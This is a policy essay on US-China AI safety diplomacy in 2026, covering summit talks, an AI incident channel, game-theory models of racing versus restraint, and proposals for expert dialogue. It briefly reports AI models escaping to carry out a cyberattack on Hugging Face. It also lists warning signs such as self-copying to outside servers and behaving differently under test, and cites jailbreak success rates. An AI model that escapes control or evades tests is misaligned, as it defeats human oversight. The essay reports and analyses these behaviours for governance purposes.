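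The ministry gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, but *China-US launch AI dialogue* records Bessent saying that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs, which is a worry about misuse. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had sounded closer to the subject of control in an interview before the summit, when he said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". But this was a metaphor, and it is not publicly known whether his colleagues repeated it in the meeting.

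Chinese scholars were more specific about what Beijing would and wouldn't like. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, and argued that only China and the United States could lead a response. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control in autonomous systems among the issues worth discussing, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules written by the United States alone. Neither speaks for the government. Still, Cai's condition is a useful guide because it concerns who writes the rules, so it would apply however much China feared losing control of AI.

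### The meeting that nearly didn't happen

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they took about four months. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether a meeting would take place later that month, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to 凤凰网. About a week later, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said it now appeared "entirely unlikely" that the two sides would meet before Xi came to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

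China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that Chinese and US trade negotiators had discussed AI. 凤凰网 reported that a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism on 24 September. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent co-chaired the dialogue and agreed on a channel for major AI incidents and another round before the end of the year.

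We can learn little about Beijing from the delay, because either side could have caused it. The Los Angeles Times found that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior American officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. In the same days, China's Foreign Ministry was accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

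The choice of He Lifeng is harder to interpret. As a vice premier, he far outranks the Foreign Ministry department head China sent to Geneva, but he was there because he runs the trade talks. Negotiating AI alongside tariffs makes it easy to trade a promise on safety for a concession on something else. That is consistent with Beijing seeing AI safety mainly as a bargaining chip, but also with the trade talks simply being the only channel that worked. Washington had also put its Treasury secretary in charge of the subject, so the arrangement wasn't China's doing alone.

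### Washington, September 2026

By the time Xi reached the White House on 24 September, the two sides had nearly swapped the roles they played in Geneva. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Xi raised human control, but his officials' summary of the talks, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), presented the joint work mostly as preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

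The summit had two results, a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" as the name for the technology in the American version, while the Chinese version was that the dialogue covers AI's risks and benefits.

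Trump's officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the American name for the talks doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines far cleverer than people. The name is American branding and isn't evidence of what either side fears.

The incident channel is the more practical result, though as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, guessed at some of these details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts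 down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test if the victim were Chinese, but might well fail Chan's. Triolo also points out that each government would have to make its own companies report incidents before it could pass them on.

China gave up hardly anything, at present, by agreeing to the channel. The break-ins that drew attention in 2026 came from American companies' models, so Beijing would mostly receive warnings. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system, Beijing would be expected to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure, which Chinese officials don't usually do. The first such warning from Beijing would be much better evidence of fear than its agreement to set up the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

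Four days after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, and in the same answer stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua. China has long held this position. Keaten and Chan noted in their coverage of the Geneva talks that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Beijing has continued to favor the UN even as it has changed how it talks about runaway AI, which suggests the preference has more to do with influence than with fear.

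### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American agenda for the next round in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected discussion of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic. Three days later Foreign Minister Wang Yi told visiting Americans that the two countries should talk more about AI and oppose the overuse of security as a justification, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His second point repeated China's complaint about export controls in milder language.

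On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls with new rules covering data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power. CNN reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the rules economic coercion and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit there. Xi asked that the two countries work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

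In Geneva, Chinese delegates had brought up export controls to change the subject from runaway AI. In Shenzhen they had a grievance only three days old, but Xi still raised human control of AI and left the protests to his ministries. I would not make too much of this, because Xi was the host and had a tariff truce to protect. But it counts against the view that Beijing will talk about AI safety only when it hopes to get chips in return.

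Bessent is the only source for the summit's best-known result on AI. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

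Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. A gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the other two. The difference matters to China's armed forces, which, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. The first rule would limit that speed much more than the later versions would. The only account is American, so it is unclear which version Xi thought he was accepting, or whether he considered it an agreement at all.

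The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it has a much weaker basis. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists the tariff truce and cuts in import duties as unfinished business for that meeting. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington was trimming the G20's own agenda. Han Lin, a consultant who advises American companies on China, told CNN that Miami is the "last chance" for anyone who wants something from Beijing before Democrats take over Congress in January.

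### Suspicion, weakness or fear

Sullivan attributes this behavior to suspicion. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative that would restrict a capability "as being a trap". This explains Geneva and the year spent on one sentence about nuclear weapons well. It seems to fit 2026 less well, when Xi was the one asking for safeguards, but Chinese officials had less reason for suspicion then, since the published accounts of that year's meetings mention no proposal to restrict a Chinese capability.

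Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, agrees that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind. A government that fears losing control of AI can test models more strictly at home, or require an emergency stop, without signing an agreement. Remler also doubts that China is behind by choice. He says many Chinese researchers were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some say a shortage of computing power may keep them from ever catching up.

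Kyle Chan draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He told the paper that China looks more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. He also thinks China is growing more concerned about loss of control and is closely watching incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Both falling behind and fearing loss of control would make China more willing to talk, so its greater willingness isn't evidence for one cause over the other. The distinction matters because willingness that comes from trailing would fade if Chinese laboratories caught up.

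Remler and Chan may be thinking of different agreements. A deal that froze both countries where they are now would lock in the American lead, so China should refuse it. A ban on systems more powerful than any yet built would constrain the United States first, and China might welcome that whether or not it feared losing control of AI. None of the talks has gone far enough to show which kind of agreement is on offer.

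The public record contains no examples of behaviour that only fear would explain, such as Chinese negotiators bringing up loss of control unprompted in closed meetings, warning Washington about an incident in a Chinese laboratory, or accepting outside testing of Chinese models without asking for chips in return. But the record is thin, and the one detailed account of a closed meeting is also the oldest. An anonymous American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen Yixin's September article reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks, but that is one person's impression.

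No agreement between the two governments so far restricts what a Chinese company may train or release. Published accounts don't show Washington asking for such a restriction, and in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in the United States.

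## Why would a difference in worry matter for policy?

Chinese fear of losing control of AI doesn't by itself give Washington a reason to act, so the advice needs a further argument. Roughly, the argument is that the United States races because it expects China to race, but a China that feared losing control would rather hold back. It would therefore probably accept an American offer of mutual restraint, and might even make concessions to get one.

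Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful for testing this step because its users must write down what each side wants. It suggests that the gap between the two countries' fears matters less than how worried the calmer country is.

### Dilemmas and stag hunts

The usual argument for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, each country wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

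*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains how fear of catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Racing alone is tempting if it probably leads to victory, but much less so if it may well destroy the winner too. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping, so both need proof of each other's good behaviour more than they need punishments.

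The underlying theory comes from *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which examines how the steps one state takes to feel safe can make another feel threatened. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when each gains little by exploiting the other and loses little by being exploited, when mutual hostility would do them great harm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. A government that fears losing control of AI sees more harm in a mutual race and less to gain from racing alone. But this fear does not directly change what it expects its rival to do, so it may still believe the rival will race.

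### How much fear a pause needs

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how bad losing control has to look before a government would stop racing out of self-interest. Their preprint is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

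In the game, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each decide once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. A C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent on surveys in which AI researchers guessed at the likelihood of something that has never happened.

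The odds of winning depend on the Frontrunner's lead and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead count for less. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Mutual pausing is stable if this holds for both states.

If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and σ is 0.1, one of the values in the paper, then both states race below a threshold of about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9 each state pauses even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

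A threshold of 1.6 is low for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone. But in this model, one of the two states still wins after a pause, safely and with the same odds as if both had raced. Governments would need more fear than this to accept a treaty under which nobody built superintelligence, if they valued today's situation less than an even chance of winning.

The model gives one reason to care more about Chinese fear than about American fear. Suppose the Frontrunner has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Its threshold for joining a mutual pause falls almost to zero, because it would probably win anyway, while the Laggard's rises to about 3.1. The trailing country therefore needs far more fear than the leader to join a pause, and most observers think China is trailing. But the trailing country needn't be more frightened than the leader, since two states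 that both put C at 4 would also meet their thresholds. American officials also often talk as if China could overtake them soon. If they believe this, the United States will act more like one of two evenly matched states.

Roussel and colleagues treat C as a single objective number that both states face, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar simplification in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which presents a model for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing against a careful rival exceeds the shared harm from the risk, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it doesn't, but they assume that both countries see the gains and risks in the same way. The premise is that the two countries see them differently, so testing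 it requires a game with a separate level of fear for each country.

### An invented example with two levels of fear

All the numbers in this example are invented. C is again the harm from losing control, but now each government uses its own estimate. The chance of losing control is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. The table gives Washington's payoffs, and Beijing's are the same with the countries swapped.

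| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 3 | −6 − 0.1C |
| **Washington races** | 10 − 0.1C | 2 − 0.2C |

If Beijing shows restraint, Washington gets 3 by doing the same and 10 − 0.1C by racing. Restraint is at least as good for Washington when 3 ≥ 10 − 0.1C, or C ≥ 70. The same is true for Beijing, so mutual restraint holds without enforcement only if both governments put C at 70 or higher.

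If Beijing races, Washington is better off restraining only when −6 − 0.1C ≥ 2 − 0.2C, which means C must be at least 80. A government with a C between 70 and 80 will therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, and one with a C above 80 will restrain regardless.

| Washington's C | Beijing's C | Result without enforcement | Washington gets | Beijing gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | Both restrain, if they trust each other | 3 | 3 |
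| 20 | 75 | Both race | −2 | −13 |
| 20 | 100 | Only Washington races | 8 | −16 |
| 20 | 20 | Both race | −2 | −2 |

Whether mutual restraint is possible depends on the lower of the two estimates. If Washington's and Beijing's estimates are both 75, restraint can hold. If Beijing's then doubled to 150, restraint would still hold, even though the two estimates would differ by 75. But if Washington's estimate is 20, restraint fails no matter how worried Beijing is.

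In the second row, Beijing is very worried but races anyway, because restraining alone would be slightly worse for it (−13.5) than racing (−13). So China could be afraid and still race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of roughly this outcome in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They see little sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, but think American talk of a race could push it into trying.

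The third row illustrates the case for leverage. Beijing is so afraid that it restrains even if Washington races. If Washington also restrained, Beijing would go from −16 to 3, a gain of 19, while Washington would go from 8 to 3, a loss of 5. Beijing could therefore give up as much as 19 in a concession to Washington, which should accept any concession worth more than 5 to it. Beijing would have to make the concession conditional on proof of American restraint, because Washington would still be tempted to accept it and race.

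If Beijing's estimate is really 20, Washington doesn't have this leverage. It might hold out for a concession, expecting to get 8 in the meantime, and end up with −2 in a mutual race. Both governments would still gain 5 from an agreement that bound them equally, but neither would have a reason to offer the other a concession for it.

So a binding agreement is worth having even if both governments are fairly calm. But in the third row, Washington would turn down an equal agreement, because it does better by racing while China restrains itself for nothing in return. Washington can therefore become less willing to restrain itself when it knows Beijing has become more afraid, the opposite of what advocates of outreach hope for.

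### The less worried side has to act

If the premise is true, the advisers are addressing the government with less reason to take their advice, because Washington is the less worried of the two. Telling Washington that Beijing is frightened might change what it demands in return for restraint, but wouldn't make it want to restrain itself. With a C of 20, Washington does 5 points better by racing if Beijing restrains itself, and 6 points better if Beijing doesn't.

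Much depends on whether American officials mean what they say about China. When Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, he implied that it might pause if they would. Taken literally, his position fits a stag hunt, and solid proof of Chinese willingness could change American policy, unless he was just giving a convenient excuse. Trump's resistance to curbs later that month, while Xi was urging safeguards, suggests that China's attitude wasn't the only obstacle. But Xi hadn't offered to limit Chinese laboratories, so nobody has really tested Bessent's reasoning.

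One reply is that governments contain people with very different fears. An official may be far more worried than their government's behavior suggests, and advice that is useless to the president could still be useful to that official. Someone who tests models for the government can compare methods with Chinese counterparts without any national decision to slow down. A member of Congress can cite Chinese concern as evidence that a safety law wouldn't just give China the lead. But neither can promise Beijing that America will restrain itself, which is what the larger proposals need.

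Washington might also restrain itself in exchange for some other benefit. In the example, if Beijing restrains itself anyway, a trade concession worth more than 5 would be enough. But this restraint lasts only as long as the benefit does. It also needs monitoring, so that Beijing can withhold the concession if an American laboratory starts racing again.

The most hopeful reply is that Washington's fear could grow. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising around the world. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI and the creation of government safety institutes. Their evidence is a poor guide to the White House in 2026, since Trump revoked the order in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they wrote, supports them better because it gave American officials a reason to worry that didn't depend on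 anyone's opinion of China. If incidents like it raised Washington's estimate from 20 to 75, mutual restraint would become possible as long as Beijing's was at least 70, whether or not Beijing was still the more worried of the two.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when humans would be most likely to lose control of it. An official in Washington who thinks that everything depends on winning should therefore have a high C as well. This is a good argument against anyone who expects victory to be both total and safe. It has less force against an official who mainly wants better cyberweapons, which could be valuable long before anyone built a superintelligence.

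Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended, but that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. A country can therefore benefit from giving away safety research even if it gets nothing back. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

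In the example, sharing safety research would lower the chance of an accident without changing C. Suppose it halved that chance for both countries. Two racing governments with estimates of C at 75 would then get −5.5 each instead of −13. But mutual restraint would now require a C of 140, so if the two had been restraining each other and getting 3 each, safer technology would give them a reason to race again and leave them worse off. No agreement currently limits what either country's laboratories may build, so there is no such restraint to undermine, and the argument for sharing looks sound.

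### Trust and bluffing

Two governments that both fear losing control still need to trust each other. In the example, a government with a C of 75 should restrain itself if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. At 72, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. A greater fear of falling behind widens the range in which a government needs some trust. If the loss from being left behind were 10 instead of 6, a government would restrain itself against a racing rival only with a C of at least 120, so the range would grow from 70–80 to 70–120. The threshold of 70 wouldn't move, because a country whose rival restrains itself isn't left behind.

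In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) studied how states can build this trust through costly signals, which are steps that would be too expensive or risky for a state that didn't want to cooperate. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral moves to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s are a famous example, since an expansionist Soviet leader would hardly have made them. Offensive realists doubt that this works in general, and hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that little empirical research has examined how states reassure one another.

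Speeches require little sacrifice by comparison, and a government may have reasons to overstate or understate its fear. Suppose Washington's estimate is 75 and Beijing's is 20. Beijing would want to sound terrified, because if Washington believed it and held back, Beijing could race alone and get 8. Now suppose Washington's is 20 and Beijing's is 100. Beijing would do better to sound calm, because if Washington knew the truth, it could race freely or demand concessions for stopping. A China frightened enough to give Washington leverage would have good reason to hide its fear. Xi's public warnings about losing control therefore fit poorly with the leverage theory, though he may have other audiences in mind.

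Washington also has to act on a guess about Beijing's estimate. If Washington's own estimate is 75, and it sees a 60 per cent chance that Beijing's is 100 and a 40 per cent chance that Beijing's is 20, it should hold back, because Beijing probably will too. It would still face a 40 per cent chance of being left behind. A reliable way to see whether Chinese laboratories were racing would help Washington more than better information about how worried Xi is.

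### Companies and time

These games treat each country as one person who decides how fast to build AI. But in America, OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to train, within whatever limits the government sets, and they race each other as well as China. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company that caused it, so a company has a reason to take more risk than its country would want. But some company heads seem more afraid than their government. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* infers from the stated fears of Western laboratory heads that cooperation with China should be possible. These heads could slow their own laboratories, and OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training in 2026, but they can't sign an agreement with Beijing or hold their American competitors to one.

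Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration also competes with the other party in elections, which can make a short-term win over China worth more to the administration than to the country. Elections also mean that Beijing would have to consider whether the next president would keep a promise made by this one.

Modeling the race as a single decision also oversimplifies it, because the race goes on for years. When Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose repeatedly, cooperation became easier if careful development brought large benefits in the meantime and the decisive breakthrough was unlikely in any given round. Each country could then punish the other for racing by racing too, provided it could detect the cheating. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate during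 the race and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation. A government that cared little about losing control at the start might then change its mind before the race ended if early accidents were bad enough to notice but still survivable.

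## What would American outreach on shared safety concerns consist of?

Outreach would require far less of either government than mutual restraint would. In most of the proposals, American officials or scientists would share information about AI risks with their Chinese counterparts, or ask them questions, in the hope of making a disaster in either country less likely. These proposals would not require any laboratory to slow down. Outreach proposals differ mainly in what the United States would give China, from a description of how it tests models to a promise not to threaten Communist Party rule. None of them depends on Beijing being more worried about losing control of AI than Washington is, though some depend on Beijing being worried.

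### Meetings of technical experts

The least sensitive proposal is for people who test AI models to meet regularly and compare methods. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, suggest that the two sides discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. For example, experts could explain how they organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, or how they use one language model to attack another. They would not share the specific tactics that made a model misbehave.

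The rule matters most in biology. Knight and Singer describe studies in which people with varying expertise try to make a compound in a secure laboratory. Researchers measure whether participants are faster or more accurate with an AI system's help than with the published literature alone. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and harmless experiments that can substitute for dangerous ones, but not how experts get the model to help. They could also compare content filters and other safeguards that sit outside a model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

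Better Chinese safeguards would help Americans even if nobody in Beijing feared losing control of AI. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting round safety controls worked on DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. Anyone can download these models, so a criminal could use one against an American hospital. The benefit of better safeguards would be limited, however, because users can strip some of them out of an open-weight model.

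In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose something similar but insist that it not become a negotiation. Their topics are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could wreck critical infrastructure. They don't list loss of control by name, but they would discuss ways of keeping models inside safe environments. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they oppose using the talks to press China to give up open-weight models. Chris McGuire wants the talks to aim for modest limits on both countries' AI, and Paul Triolo thinks they could define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both men expect too much too soon.

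Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own AI safer because that serves its interests, whatever the other does. Talks between them would let each see how well the other understands a danger. A Chinese official who says that China takes a risk "very seriously" may be bluffing, but Sheehan thinks a technical conversation often shows whether anyone has done serious work on it. He concedes that understanding doesn't guarantee action. Such a conversation is still better evidence than a speech, because an official can't easily improvise answers about how a test works.

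Meetings between experts depend very little on the premise that Beijing fears losing control of AI more than Washington does. A government worried only about terrorists using AI would still have reason to attend, and the fear needn't last because either side could stop at any time. The experts do need access to someone with power at home, or they can't change anything there. American willingness to meet may depend more on confidence than on Beijing's fears. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan says Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more room to approve the talks.

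Chinese officials turned the Geneva meeting into an argument about chips, and the usual objection to further outreach is that they would do so again. Knight and Singer blame a mismatch between the delegations in Geneva, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. They suggest inviting researchers who are close to the Chinese government but outside it, such as those in the China AI Safety and Development Association. For official talks, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* recommends talking to the science ministry about the long-term direction of AI and to the industry ministry about applications and standards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a single institution with the ability to test models, security authority and diplomatic coordination, so both would have to assemble a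 mixed team.

The two governments made this problem worse in September by putting AI under the trade talks. But the chip dispute hasn't stopped them from talking. Three days after Washington tightened its controls in November, they pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A pledge is easy to make and doesn't show that a technical meeting would stay on its subject.

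Sheehan says America should walk away if Chinese officials care only about chips. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also rejects any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. Refusing such a deal is sensible, since a safety programme adopted only to please a foreign government would probably be half-hearted. But leaving the talks makes less sense if Americans can lose just an hour to complaints about chips and then return to discussing red teams.

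### What 44 documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports that laboratories published with new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and pulled out 430 quotations about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic. Agreement was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some overlap but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

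| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Systems that are opaque to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
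| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most about ordinary product safety. Loss of control falls under "dangerous capabilities", where Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control. But American documents discussed these dangers far more widely, so as of spring 2024 the documents were evidence against the claim that Beijing was more worried than Washington. Even chemical weapons were framed differently in China, where a state-linked institute's safety test put hazardous chemicals in the broad category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

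Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss testing for national security dangers and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave reliability to standards bodies, labels on AI-generated content to companies, and newer ideas, such as using AI to make AI safer, to unofficial dialogue. The official agenda therefore comes from the moderate row of the table. That is reasonable because governments can agree completely about something unimportant, and the researchers warn that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. Among the unpromising topics, limits on computing power matter most for this debate because they are one of the more practical ways to slow AI down.

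The study is now a poor guide to Washington's position. About 85 per cent of its American quotations come from executive-branch documents, above all Biden's order on AI, which Trump has revoked. Two researchers classified each case and settled disagreements by discussion, so the grades also depend on their judgement. A repeat today would find more Chinese writing about loss of control, because the study's Chinese documents predate Framework 2.0 and Xi's Shanghai speech.

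### Shared terms and warning signs

In April 2026, three Americans tried a more direct approach, spending six days in Shanghai and Beijing talking specifically about loss of control. They were Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent who had twice served on the National Security Council staff; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official; and Karson Elmgren, a China researcher. According to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026), Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring could help humans oversee complex systems, and Kelly presented a method for spotting trouble early.

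Kelly's method borrows "indications and warning" from intelligence work, in which analysts list the observable signs that tend to come before a crisis and then watch for them. For a runaway AI system, the signs might include a model copying itself to an outside server or behaving differently when it detects a test. If two governments had the same list, they would notice the same signs and could describe them to each other in an emergency.

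This proposal works only if Beijing fears loss of control at least enough to watch for it, but it doesn't require Beijing to accept any limit on its own AI. Kelly and colleagues report finding a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't say what any Chinese official told them, so their account is better evidence that some Americans want this dialogue than that Chinese decision-makers do.

The two governments would also need to agree on what the terms in a shared list mean, because *shikong* ("loss of control") can refer to anything from a malfunction to a system that nobody can stop. Agreeing on definitions would be tedious for translators and engineers, but it would give away almost nothing, and an incident channel would be hard to use without them.

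### Showing Beijing the Hugging Face attack

Helen Toner goes further and suggests that Americans explain one of their own failures, the Hugging Face attack. Toner (2026) calls it the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. She says AI developers had long expected something like it, and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. The Center for American Progress quotes her as saying that Americans could do a lot to influence Beijing by being open about what they have seen and how they are responding. The think tank proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and letting the Chinese side ask questions.

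The briefing is meant to make Chinese officials more worried about losing control of AI, so it would be less necessary if they already feared this more than Washington did. It also has to reach people with influence. If it does, it should work better than the arguments the Americans brought to Geneva, which Chinese delegates dismissed as academic, because the Americans would be describing a real event. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack in a blog post, so the sensitive part would be the answers to questions about how the models got out.

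Chinese officials might draw a lesson from a briefing on the attack that Washington doesn't want. ChinaTalk found that some Chinese commentators presented the attack as another case of dangerous American AI losing control. They contrasted OpenAI's risk-taking with Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to repair its security. Others were more cautious and asked how Chinese organisations should respond to such threats. A briefing could strengthen either reaction, and the first leads to demands on American companies rather than more care in Chinese laboratories.

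Chinese state television had already made such a demand in a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. It said that Washington must first prove its rules work on its own companies, with public disclosure and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this condition. The government restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, since the administration keeps its framework for approving new models secret and Chinese officials therefore can't verify it.

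### A Chinese case for talking

*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the argument from the Chinese side. Xiao's most distinctive point is that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and in a crisis it might retaliate for an accident.

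This danger exists even if neither government believes that AI could permanently escape human control. If an American AI agent took down a Chinese power company's systems, the attack would look the same to Beijing's generals whether or not anyone had ordered it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a related case from that spring, when a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries during an American operation against Iran.

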